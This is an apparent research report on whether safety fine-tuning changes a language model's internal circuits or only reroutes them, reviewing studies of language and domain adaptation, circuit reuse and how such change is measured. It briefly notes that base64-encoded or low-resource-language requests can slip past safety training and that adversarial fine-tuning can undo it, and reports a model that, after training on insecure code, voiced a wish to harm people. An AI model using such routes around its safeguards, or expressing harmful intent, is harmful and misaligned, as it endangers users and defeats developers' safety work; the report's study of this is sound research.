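# What language and domain adaptation can tell us about the depth of safety fine-tuning

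## The argument from language adaptation to safety training

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model to decline harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Researchers disagree about whether it changes the mechanisms the model uses to compute its answers or only changes when each mechanism is used. One argument for the second possibility draws on language and domain adaptation. Developers often adapt an existing model to a new language or specialist field by training it on billions of further tokens (words or pieces of words), and researchers who look inside such models often find that they still use their old mechanisms. Safety fine-tuning usually uses far less data, so some infer that it can hardly build new ones.

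### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In pretraining, a developer runs the network over a large collection of books, code and web pages and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict text and not yet to behave as an assistant. A model can learn a lot from prediction alone. For example, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a worked multiplication correctly takes some grasp of how to multiply. A base model can even serve as a crude assistant if its input looks like a dialogue between a user and an assistant.

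In continued pretraining, the developer trains an existing model further on its original task, predicting the next token. The new training text is a large body of, say, Hungarian or medical writing.

Turning a base model into a usable assistant takes other methods, collectively called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with model answers and trains the network to reproduce the answers. Preference training uses judgments about which of several answers is better. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the model for answers that people prefer and penalizes it for the rest. A newer form, direct preference optimization, adjusts the weights directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Developers often use these methods in sequence. Safety fine-tuning uses the same methods. For example, a model answer may be a polite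 refusal, and a preference pair may rank that refusal above an answer that gives dangerous instructions.

### Circuits, and what training can do to them

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a particular computation. In most of the examples below, the components are attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers find circuits by running the model on two slightly different prompts, replacing one head's output in the second run with its output from the first, and checking whether the answer changes. Training can leave a circuit's function unchanged, change when the circuit acts, or add a new one.

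Reuse means that the same components do the same job after training as before, perhaps more strongly. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B, an open model from Meta, sentences that put an apple in box F and a computer in box Q, then asked what box F contains. A circuit of 72 heads reproduced the base model's full accuracy of 66%. Versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%, and the same 72 heads recovered 88% to 89% of that performance. In a version fine-tuned on user conversations, they recovered 97%. Even in this textbook case, though, fine-tuning added components as well as strengthening existing ones, since a new search of the arithmetic-tuned models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one.

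In rerouting, existing components stay, but training changes when they act or which outputs they lead to. Models often drop a correct answer when the user adds a remark such as "I think the answer is B." Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, traced this tendency in multiple-choice tests to a handful of attention heads that base models already have. Most base models follow such cues in plain text, but in chat format they rarely answer correctly to begin with, so they have few correct answers to drop. Fine-tuning a Llama base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a cue, raised its rate of switching in chat format to that of a model trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting eight heads undid 54% to 73% of those switches, compared with at most 3% for random heads, so the training had extended an existing mechanism to chat format.

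A new circuit performs a computation that the base model did not, using components or connections that training has given a new role. Toy networks show the contrast with reuse most clearly. In *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), small networks that had learned addition then learned subtraction, which uses the same internal frequencies in a different combination. Those with a compact addition circuit needed 640 passes through the training data, compared with 1,410 for an untrained network. On another operation, networks that had learned addition were slower, taking 1,800 to 2,020 passes compared with 1,200 for untrained ones. The old circuit did not help there, so the network probably had to build a new one. Learning speed is only indirect evidence for this, since it does not show the new circuit itself.

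Some changes in real models are hard to classify as either rerouting or new circuits. One example involves backtracking, which is when a reasoning model drops one approach and tries another. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed a direction (a particular pattern of internal activity) from a base model. Adding it to the activity of a version fine-tuned for reasoning increased backtracking, but adding it to the base model did not. The direction therefore existed before fine-tuning, while the machinery that responds to it by backtracking seems to have come from fine-tuning. Whether this counts as rerouting or a new circuit depends on how much of the downstream response already existed, and Ward and colleagues identified only one component of the mechanism, in one reasoning model.

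### The argument, step by step

With these terms the inference can be written out:

1. Continued pretraining on billions of tokens, in a new language or field, mostly reuses circuits that the model already had.
2. Safety fine-tuning uses far less data than that.
3. Less training data means less new machinery inside the model.
4. Therefore safety fine-tuning builds no new circuits and only reroutes existing ones.

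This is a reconstruction. No single author appears to have defended all four steps together, and the strands come from separate literatures.

Support for the first step comes partly from work on grammar. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) examined how models from five families make verbs agree with their subjects in 29 languages, and found that languages with visible verb endings rely on overlapping sets of attention heads. This is consistent with a new language reusing existing grammar circuits. But the models already handled many languages, so the study could not compare them before and after learning a new one. How adaptation itself changes a model is still an open question, and *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) sets out to test whether adapting a model to a language with little available text edits an existing mechanism or recruits extra capacity.

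The closest published argument to the third step is what *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil et al., 2026) calls the "data view". On this view, adapting a model to a new task takes so little data compared with pretraining that the difference is evidence the adaptation is superficial. The paper presents this as one of three views in earlier work, and it concerns adaptation to tasks in general, not safety in particular.

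Several studies of safety training independently point toward the conclusion. *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* describes such training as teaching a choice between fulfilling and refusing a request, which a few essential components can implement. The work's project page, *Superficial SA Hypothesis*, attributes the result to units that originally had other functions. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) provides evidence on the other side. It compared several kinds of fine-tuning and found that only safety training disturbed the model's internal features mostly in the earlier layers, which is hard to reconcile with a small change made just before the output. Disturbed features don't establish that new circuits formed, but the result does suggest that safety training differs from other kinds of fine-tuning and that it is risky to draw conclusions about it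 from them.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, it relies on the claim that adaptation only reuses circuits. If adaptation *mostly* reuses them, some new machinery may appear even there, and less training might still produce a smaller amount of it. Second, the argument infers less new machinery from less data, which would be reasonable if the two kinds of training differed only in volume. But they also differ in what they reward, and perhaps in how unfamiliar the target behavior is to the base model. A small amount of data that teaches a new behavior could in principle change the model more than a large amount that reinforces an existing one. Volume is also not always a good guide to effect. In the cue-following experiment, changing the number of examples more than four thousandfold had little effect on how often the model switched its answer.

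### Where the idea came from

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave a name to the intuition that post-training is a thin layer over pretraining. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, while alignment (the paper's word for training a model to serve its users) "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Zhou, Liu and colleagues reasoned that, if so, a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment. They fine-tuned a base model of 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens, and asked people to compare its answers with those of leading systems on 300 test prompts. People judged its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer its answers to those of a model of the same size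 trained on 52,000 examples.

Only 13 of the thousand examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests, yet the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It learned some safe behavior from those few examples, but it responded safely to only six of the ten prompts with malicious intent, and it did worse when the intent was implicit.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, another early paper, supported the same view. It reported that a base model can perform strongly without any fine-tuning if its prompt contains well-chosen examples.

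Critics disputed the claim about small data. One forum reply, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, objected that the LIMA results included no benchmark tests. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) ran such tests in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on growing sets of up to 10,000 examples and scored them on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Errors of style and format leveled off after about 100 examples, but accuracy kept rising with the number of examples $D$ along a power law, $P \propto D^{1/b}$, where $P$ is accuracy and $b$ is a constant fitted to each case. Most of the gain came from better reasoning.

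One of their comparisons shows how the earlier impression could arise. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter base model once on LIMA's thousand examples and once on a thousand mathematics problems. The mathematics version solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA version 14.7%. Yet the LIMA version's answers looked good enough that an AI judge preferred them 84.4% of the time. Raghavendra and colleagues concluded that the hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

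That is a strong objection to the hypothesis as a general claim, but a weaker one to the argument about safety. Accuracy can rise because an existing circuit gets stronger, as it did in the box-tracking experiment, so a rising curve does not show that anything new has appeared. Refusing is also not much like mathematics. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part of what alignment teaches from the rest, and found that part sufficient for safety and for removing toxic language, while a gap remained on mathematics and factual questions. The hypothesis may well hold best for safety.

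Anwar, Saparov and colleagues' 2024 survey, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, reported that several studies had theorized that fine-tuning changes a model superficially, adding a thin wrapper around capabilities from pretraining. These studies included the 2023 "wrapper" experiments of Jain and colleagues. The survey also cited a finding that fine-tuning can sometimes add capabilities, and called for more work on how far it alters a model's mechanisms. The evidence at the time leaned toward superficial change but did not settle the question.

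This older evidence comes from smaller models and lighter post-training than developers use today. Marks and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that it is "very poorly understood" how far post-training only draws out what a model already had, and they expect that description to fit less well as developers scale up post-training. They also warn that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, which would bias researchers toward finding the older ones. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that the evidence is compatible with shallow alignment in selected models but does not establish that core reasoning circuits go unchanged everywhere.

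### Three senses of depth

Part of the trouble is the word "superficial", which has done duty for at least three different properties.

*Structural change* is how far training alters the model's circuits themselves, as opposed to their strength or what triggers them. The numbered argument concerns only structural change. *Persistence* is how well a trained behavior survives later training. *Breadth* is how far the behavior extends to situations unlike the training examples.

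Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior broadly without changing its internal structure deeply, and the reverse can also happen. In work that Marks and colleagues review, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and the model began to express a wish to harm people in conversations that had nothing to do with code. This broad change in behavior looks structurally shallow. In GPT-4o, researchers traced it largely to an internal feature that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary pretraining text, so training had amplified something already present. The toy network that learns one new arithmetic operation is the reverse case, because it develops new internal machinery but its behavior changes only for that operation.

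The same distinctions apply to safety fine-tuning. Developers do most of it in English, and Anwar and colleagues note that its effects tend to spread to many other languages, though they can fail in languages with little training text or when someone encodes a request in base64, a scheme that turns text into strings of letters and digits. So the training is fairly broad, though patchy. It is much less persistent, because a small amount of further fine-tuning on adversarial examples can effectively undo it. We can't tell from either fact whether the training built a new circuit or rerouted an old one, since either kind could be fragile or robust.

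A fourth usage of "depth" is common enough to cause confusion. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) measures depth by how many tokens into a response the effect of safety training reaches. A refusal that depends on its opening words is shallow in this sense, regardless of which circuits produce it.

### What to check, and in what order

The adaptation evidence comes first because the rest of the argument depends on it. The questions are what researchers found when they compared a model before and after it learned a new language or field, and how much of the old circuitry still did its old job. Measurement comes next. "The same circuit" can mean the same heads, the same function or a high recovery score, and researchers who look only for the old circuit will tend to miss additions, as the 175-head circuits show.

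The comparison with safety training then requires three separate checks. The first is how much the amount of data differs, counting tokens, repeated passes and the different stages of post-training. The second is whether the two kinds of training reward the same thing, since language adaptation rewards predicting the next token and safety training often rewards producing a preferred response. The third is how new the behavior is to the base model, since its pretraining text may have included many refusals.

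The report then turns from the analogy to direct evidence from multilingual models with safety training, where researchers can inspect the mechanisms behind refusals. Last, it covers persistence and whether more safety data makes the behavior harder to remove. Persistence is the property that matters most to anyone who releases a model for others to fine-tune, and the four-step argument, even if sound, would not settle it.

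## Establishing what language and domain adaptation change inside a model

The first step of the argument is that a model trained further on a new language or field mostly keeps using the circuits it already had. Two kinds of study seem relevant. Some check whether the same components of a multilingual model do the same work in each language. Others compare a model before and after further training, and only these measure adaptation directly.

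A circuit that serves both English and Spanish could have arisen in several ways. The model may have learned a rule in English and then reused the same circuit for Spanish. It may have learned both languages at once and built a single circuit for both. Or it may have started with separate circuits that merged during training. All three could produce the same finished model, so finding a shared circuit doesn't show which one happened.

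### Grammar in models that already know several languages

One well-studied shared circuit makes a verb agree with its subject, as in "the executive has" and "the executives have". Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, searched for it in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. When they copied activity between sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, one attention head in layer 13 had the largest effect on the choice of verb. The head's output varies along one direction, with plural subjects toward one end and singular toward the other. A few neurons in the same layer and later ones respond to that signal by promoting the matching verb form.

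The same head had the same role in Spanish. To test this, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction they had computed from English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model processed Spanish ones. This switched the model's verbs from singular to plural, and subtracting the direction did the reverse, with little change to the other likely next words. The two circuits weren't identical. One later layer contributed more in Spanish, where it had neurons specific to languages other than English. Two other Gemma models also had a head with a similar role. But Ferrando and Costa-jussà studied only one model family and two related languages, and they warn against assuming that more distant languages work the same way.

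The 29-language study by Gidi and colleagues suggests the warning was justified. They scored every attention head on how far it restored the right verb ending, then correlated the scores between pairs of languages within the same model. A correlation of 1 would mean the heads have the same relative importance in both languages. Among languages that visibly conjugate their verbs, the average correlation was 0.59, and it ranged from 0.50 to 0.69 depending on which grammatical persons the test contrasted. Correlations were much lower in comparisons with languages such as Chinese and Swedish, which don't mark the subject on the verb. English marks it only in the third person singular ("she speaks"), and its correlations with the conjugating languages were higher in exactly those cases.

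So sharing is partial, and it depends on whether two languages need the same operation. The measurements cover only attention heads, and they come from formulaic prompts that ask the model to conjugate a given verb, counting only the cases it got right. Still, they suggest that a model adapting to a new language should reuse more of its machinery when the language needs an operation the model already performs, and less when the grammar requires an unfamiliar one.

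The shared circuits in BLOOM, a multilingual model, came at least partly from learning many languages together. Gidi and colleagues examined eight checkpoints from its pretraining, between step 1,000 and step 300,000, and found that similarity between languages tended to rise. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on five languages, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, plus one model that saw no English. In every 12-layer model, the middle layers developed internal features that respond to the same content across languages. The model without English showed the same pattern.

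A network that learns several languages together tends to form shared features regardless of which language dominates, if any. Shared features in such a network are therefore weak evidence about whether training a finished English model on Hungarian for the first time would preserve its English circuits or replace them.

### What changed when models learned a new language

Japanese is the best language for studying that situation, because developers have released several adapted models along with the original models. In *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) compared three 13-billion-parameter models. Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 90% of them English and 0.1% Japanese. Swallow is Llama 2 after continued pretraining on another 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

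The researchers used the logit lens, which takes the final step that converts a model's internal activity into next-word probabilities and applies it to earlier layers. This gives a rough reading of which word the model is heading toward at each layer. When Llama 2 had to produce a Japanese word, its intermediate layers favored the English equivalent. LLM-jp's intermediate layers favored Japanese, and English was almost absent in tasks that involved only Japanese. Swallow's showed a mixture of the two. Even on French and Chinese tasks, they gave noticeable probability to Japanese words, though usually less than to English ones. Swallow's continued pretraining seems to have added Japanese as an intermediate language without removing English.

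That doesn't show a new circuit. The logit lens gives a reading of the content at each layer but doesn't identify the heads and neurons that produced it. The same components that carried English words before training could be carrying Japanese words after it. Vocabulary may also have affected the comparison. Swallow's developers enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to about 43,000 tokens, so Llama 2 may need several tokens for a Japanese word that Swallow covers in one or two. Zhong and colleagues multiplied the probabilities of a word's tokens, which could make Japanese look weaker in Llama 2 than it is. They also had only 166 test items.

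*Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a newer pair of models, the base model Qwen3 8B and a version with continued pretraining on Japanese. At each layer, the study linked the tokens of a sentence into a tree according to how close their internal representations were, then counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Japanese training changed the trees for Japanese text, but the distances from English to Japanese and from English to Chinese stayed about the same. This is consistent with the model changing how it handles Japanese while reusing a common framework across languages. Like the logit lens, this method describes how the model's representations are arranged, not the circuits that compute them.

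Mixture-of-experts models let researchers see more directly which parts of a model handle which language. Each layer has many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. OLMoE, an open model of this type, has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. It had been trained on about 5 trillion tokens, mostly English. In *Leveraging Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models for Efficient Language Adaptation*, Khandelwal, Mosbach and colleagues (2026) trained it on 35 billion more, drawn evenly from English, Arabic, Czech, Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Russian. They expected routing to become more sensitive to language, with different experts handling different languages.

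The original model sent text in languages other than English to a fairly narrow set of experts. During training, the router spread that text more widely, though still less widely than English. Differences in routing between languages stayed about the same in the middle layers and grew mainly in the last ones, where languages that shared more vocabulary tended to be routed similarly. The researchers then adapted the model to more related languages by updating only a few chosen experts in the last two layers, which made up less than 2% of all parameters. The results were competitive with those from retraining the final layers completely.

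This is the clearest sign that language adaptation leaves much of a model's organization in place and makes its most specific changes near the output. The result includes some rerouting, in the sense used here, because the router changed which experts received a given text. It can't establish reuse in the strict sense, since an expert's weights may change while it keeps receiving the same kind of text. Harrasse and colleagues also compared their own small models before and after fine-tuning. The models got better at languages they had been weak in as existing features and the links between them grew stronger. Those features help assemble words from fragments and produce output in the right language.

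Some developers now design training on the assumption that a model can reuse its existing weights. *Enemray* (2026) describes adapting a model to Hassaniya, a variety of Arabic spoken mainly in Mauritania. Continued pretraining updates only the first ten and last two of the model's 42 layers, so anything the middle 30 contribute to Hassaniya at that stage must come from their old weights. Because the design imposes this reuse, it can't show how the model would have adapted if every layer had been trainable. The supervised training that follows updates every layer, so in this project, at least, post-training updates more layers than language adaptation does.

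### When adaptation damages an old ability

Reuse also requires the old circuits to survive the new training. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, show how quickly that can fail. They trained two versions of Llama 2 7B on Basque, which had made up less than 0.005% of the model's original text. One version was trained only on Basque, about 4.7 billion tokens of it, and the other on a mixture that was 20% English.

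Both versions learned to predict Basque text about equally well. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 23.64 to 3.35 with English and to 3.58 without it. The researchers then tested in-context learning, the ability to work out a task from examples in the prompt. A typical prompt contains lines such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", from which the model should infer that the task is to give the largest number. These tasks need no knowledge of any particular language, so there is no obvious reason why learning Basque would make a model worse at them. The table shows each model's percentage of correct answers before and after training.

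| Model and new language | Before | After, with English | After, without English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 44.67 | 43.43 | 20.12 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 49.23 | 47.80 | 29.43 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 51.90 | 50.23 | 43.59 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 41.32 | 42.04 | 41.19 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 44.67 | 32.60 | 23.80 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 44.67 | 30.79 | 27.34 |

When the smaller Llama 2 trained on Basque alone, its score dropped to nearly zero within the first few steps and then recovered slowly and incompletely. At step 100, its weights had moved seven times as far from their starting values as those of the version trained on both Basque and English, and by step 1,000 fifteen times as far. The Basque-only version scored 28.89% on multiple-choice tests in Basque, compared with 34.14% for the version with English and 27.43% for the original model. Including English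 in only the first tenth of the training steps prevented almost all of the harm.

Two runs with the same objective predicted Basque almost equally well, but in-context learning stayed intact in one and was badly impaired in the other. Elhady and colleagues measured behavior and weights but did not trace circuits, so it is unclear whether training overwrote the mechanism for in-context learning or the mechanism survived but stopped responding to these prompts. Either way, continued pretraining does not guarantee that a model will reuse its existing mechanisms.

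The starting model matters too. Llama 3.1 8B lost almost nothing, and it could already predict Basque well before it received the extra training, with a perplexity of 2.18. This suggests that less familiar text causes more disruption, though the models differ in many other ways. Including English text doesn't always prevent losses. Llama 2 lost more than a quarter of its score on Arabic and Indonesian even with English in the mixture.

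### Arithmetic and other tasks

Studies of training on a particular field or task come closer to examining individual circuits. The box-tracking experiment by Prakash and colleagues is still one of the best demonstrations that a known circuit can survive further training. Some of the circuit's 72 attention heads collect information about where the relevant box appears in the text, others pass that position along, and the rest use it to look up the object. These roles were the same in the base model and its fine-tuned versions. When the researchers copied the activity of these heads from a fine-tuned model into the base model, the base model got better at the task. The two models evidently represent positions in compatible ways, and the fine-tuned one does so more effectively.

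However, the three fine-tuned models don't give equally strong evidence of reuse. Vicuna, the version trained on user conversations, relied almost entirely on the old circuit, but its accuracy was 67% against the base model's 66%, so there was hardly any improvement for a new mechanism to explain. The two versions trained on arithmetic, Goat and FLoat, both reached 82%, a gain of 16 points. With only the original 72 heads running, Goat scored 73% and FLoat 72%. Six or seven points of the gain therefore remain, and the other nine or ten depend on components outside the original circuit. So a circuit that recovers nearly 90% of a model's performance can account for less than half of what the model gained from training, although this split is approximate because heads interact.

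The training method made little difference. FLoat's training adjusted all of the model's weights, while Goat's used LoRA, a lower-compute technique that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. Both models ended up with enlarged circuits of about the same size.

The base model already did fairly well at box tracking. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, suspected that choosing such a task had shaped the earlier findings, so they picked five kinds of mathematics problem on which base models do badly, such as sums, number sequences and least common multiples. They fine-tuned models of 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and extracted the circuit for each task at successive checkpoints. They treated a circuit as a network whose nodes are attention heads and other components and whose edges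 are the connections between them. To measure change, they counted the nodes that differed from one checkpoint to the next, expressed each count as a percentage of the nodes in the initial circuit, and averaged the percentages over training. They did the same for edges.

Edges changed at two to three times the rate of nodes on the three highlighted tasks. Most of the components stayed, while training rewired the connections among them. The new connections were concentrated in the middle layers, and the earliest layers hardly changed.

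Wang and colleagues call the result a new circuit, which is reasonable because the definition used here counts connections with a new role, and the models' performance did go from poor to good. But the measure only shows which connections matter, not what they compute, and it depends on how many connections the researchers chose to include. Also, a circuit extracted from a model that fails at a task reproduces whatever the model does instead of the correct calculation. Still, the contrast with box tracking makes sense. In box tracking, fine-tuning mostly strengthened a mechanism that already worked, while here there was no adequate mechanism and fine-tuning reorganized the connections.

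Training can also reduce a model's dependence on a circuit that already works. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, through its pretraining on about 4 trillion tokens. One test used sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". From 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training stage, the model depended heavily on the circuit identified for this task, which scored 50% to 70% on a measure of how necessary it was. After a final stage of about 51 billion tokens of curated text, the score was between 9% and 13%. The developers lowered the learning rate during that stage, so the new text may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, the result counts against the view that circuits stop changing early in pretraining.

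### New facts

Test scores alone show the difference between general abilities and facts. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, compared models adapted to Japanese with models trained on a large amount of Japanese from the start. They estimated training compute as the number of parameters times the number of tokens. On mathematics and general knowledge questions translated into Japanese, scores rose with the logarithm of total training compute, regardless of the language of the training text. On questions about Japanese culture, scores followed the compute used for training on Japanese alone, and the adapted models fell on roughly the same line as the models trained from scratch.

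For example, one adapted version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 53.2% to 60.0% on Japanese mathematics problems, a skill it largely had already. Its scores on two sets of questions about Japan rose much more, from 30.7 to 58.3 and from 27.5 to 65.5. General abilities learned in English apparently carry over to Japanese, but they do little or nothing to reduce the training needed to learn about Japan. Across the models, total training compute accounted for only 60% of the variation in general scores, and compute used for Japanese training accounted for only 57% of the variation in cultural scores. The models also came from different developers, and none had more than 32 billion parameters.

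These scores can't show whether the new facts needed new circuits. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied that question in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* using invented people, who could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. Each had a name, birth date, city, university, field of study and employer. The researchers turned these details into text and continued pretraining four small models on it: TinyLlama, Phi-1.5 and two sizes of GPT-2. They distinguished *relevant new knowledge*, which extends something the model already represents (for example, by adding a relation to a familiar person), from *completely new knowledge*, which concerns something absent from the model's weights.

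Models picked up relevant new knowledge more efficiently. Throughout training, circuits for it more often placed the right answer among the ten likeliest next tokens than circuits for completely new knowledge did. Existing structure therefore helps, much as the reuse view would predict. But the circuits for both kinds of knowledge changed shape as training went on. To track this, Ou and colleagues measured how evenly importance was spread over a circuit's connections. If $P(e)$ is the share of total importance that belongs to connection $e$, the circuit's entropy is

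$$H = -\sum_e P(e)\log P(e)$$

Entropy is high when many connections contribute about equally and low when a few dominate. It fell quickly at first, while the set of important connections was still shifting, and then more slowly once that set had mostly settled. The researchers call the first period circuit formation and the second optimization. The second period began after seven passes through the data in the smallest GPT-2, four in the larger one, and one in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5.

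A falling curve might only reflect how importance scores behave during training, so the follow-up experiment is more informative. The researchers recorded which connections made up the circuit in the smaller GPT-2 at four points in training: the start, just before the phase change, just after it, and the end. They then ran each fixed set of connections with the weights from every stage of training. All four sets improved only during the optimization phase, not during the formation phase. By the end of training, the sets recorded after the phase change performed 54% better on average than those recorded before it.

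This result counts against pure reuse for new facts. If training had only strengthened the original connections, the original set should have done about as well as the later sets once it had the final weights. In the one very small model tested, it improved but still did worse, which suggests that the old connections carry some of the new knowledge, though not as well as the connections that training brought in.

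Later work finds a similar pattern in somewhat larger models. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, gave real concepts such as "dog" made-up names and taught the facts about them to models of up to 8 billion parameters. Circuits for the renamed concepts grew denser and more tightly connected over roughly the first one and a half passes through the data, and leveled off after about the fifth. The models presumably already knew about dogs under the usual name, so structure built up even when they were attaching familiar properties to an unfamiliar word. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated biographies, the circuits briefly became denser, then thinned out as the models forgot some of what they had learned.

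Such structure may not last. Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, continued the pretraining of three assistant models on up-to-date versions of 9,171 Wikipedia articles, whose older versions the models had probably seen before. In the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, they compared the circuit for recalling facts before training with the circuit after each pass. Most of the original connections had disappeared after the first pass, and the overlap with the original circuit kept falling. The models also learned facts and then lost them. When the same small model was trained for 100 passes on just the 100 most relevant articles, its recall peaked at about 38% within the first five passes and then fell to between 20% and 23%.

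This appears to be the strongest evidence against reuse, because most of the old circuit disappeared even though the new text closely resembled the old, but it is also the hardest to interpret. The circuit analysis covers a single small model and one type of question, about who leads a given country. The circuit is defined as the 50,000 highest-scoring connections, so small changes in the scores can move many connections on or off the list. The connections also kept being replaced without the model lastingly recalling the facts, which looks more like instability than the construction of a new mechanism. Mousavi and colleagues conclude that training failed to consolidate the facts in any stable set of connections.

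### How much of the first step survives

Adaptation probably does mostly reuse existing circuits for grammar and general abilities, but the evidence is indirect. None of the language studies above follows a known grammar circuit through continued pretraining. The claim instead rests on two separate findings, that finished multilingual models share grammar circuits across languages and that adapted models keep much of their earlier organization. Tracking the agreement head in Gemma 2B while the model learns a new language with verb conjugation would be a far better test. The Basque results show that reuse also requires a training mixture that doesn't destroy the old abilities first.

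The claim doesn't hold in general for new facts. Existing components still take part, and facts that connect to existing knowledge are easier to learn, but training changes which connections are used for recall. In these studies, "new circuit" nearly always means new connections among existing components. Nobody found a separate module that training had built from scratch, and the argument about safety shouldn't depend on whether such modules appear.

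A more accurate first step in the argument is therefore that continued pretraining tends to reuse circuits for operations the base model already performs, and to reorganize connections where the new text requires operations it could not perform. Swallow still processed Japanese through English after 100 billion tokens of mostly Japanese training, while training on a few thousand short problems rewired the mathematics models' circuits. The comparison is rough because the researchers measured different things in the two cases, but it suggests that the novelty of the material predicts structural change better than its volume does. If so, the small size of safety datasets is not enough to show that safety fine-tuning builds nothing new, unless the base model already had the behavior being taught.

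## Checking that circuit reuse was measured in comparable ways

Studies of language adaptation often measure different things from studies of safety training. Zhong and colleagues read likely words off the intermediate layers of Japanese models, Khandelwal and colleagues tracked which experts received each token, and Gidi and colleagues scored attention heads. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* followed thousands of small internal features. If the language studies find reuse and the safety study finds disruption, the different measures could explain part of the contrast, because the same pair of models can look almost unchanged under one measure and heavily altered under another.

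### Cosine similarity of activations and weights

A model's activations at one layer form a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow. If $a$ is the arrow before training and $b$ the arrow for the same text afterwards, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Researchers can also use this score to compare two sets of weights.

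Two vectors can have a cosine similarity near 1 and still differ in ways that matter. If they have equal length and a cosine of 0.98, they are about 11 degrees apart, and the difference between them is a fifth as long as either vector. That difference could matter a lot if later layers are sensitive to its direction. Similarly, preference training can change behavior while leaving the weights nearly identical. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on length, so it can't detect a change that only makes a signal stronger.

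The fine-tuning study shows that a high similarity score can hide a lot of change. It trained separate copies of Gemma 3 1B, a small chat model from Google, on different tasks, three of them with 2,000 examples each. It then compared activations before and after training on 100 held-out examples per task. It did this once with the raw activations and once after passing them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 262,144. The dictionary came from the model before this training and stayed fixed. The table gives the cosine similarities at an early and a late layer.

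| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Features, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

Safety training would seem to have changed almost nothing if a researcher looked only at raw activations, but quite a lot, about as much as mathematics training did, if they looked only at features.

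The feature scores are sensitive to slight shifts in the activations, which can remove a feature from the description because it switches off completely when its signal falls below a threshold. The study reports no control that replaces training with a random shift of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the drop from 0.980 to 0.707 is specific to what the model learned. The starting model had also already been through instruction tuning and could presumably refuse some requests, so the experiment measures the effect of additional safety training, not the change from a base model to a safe one.

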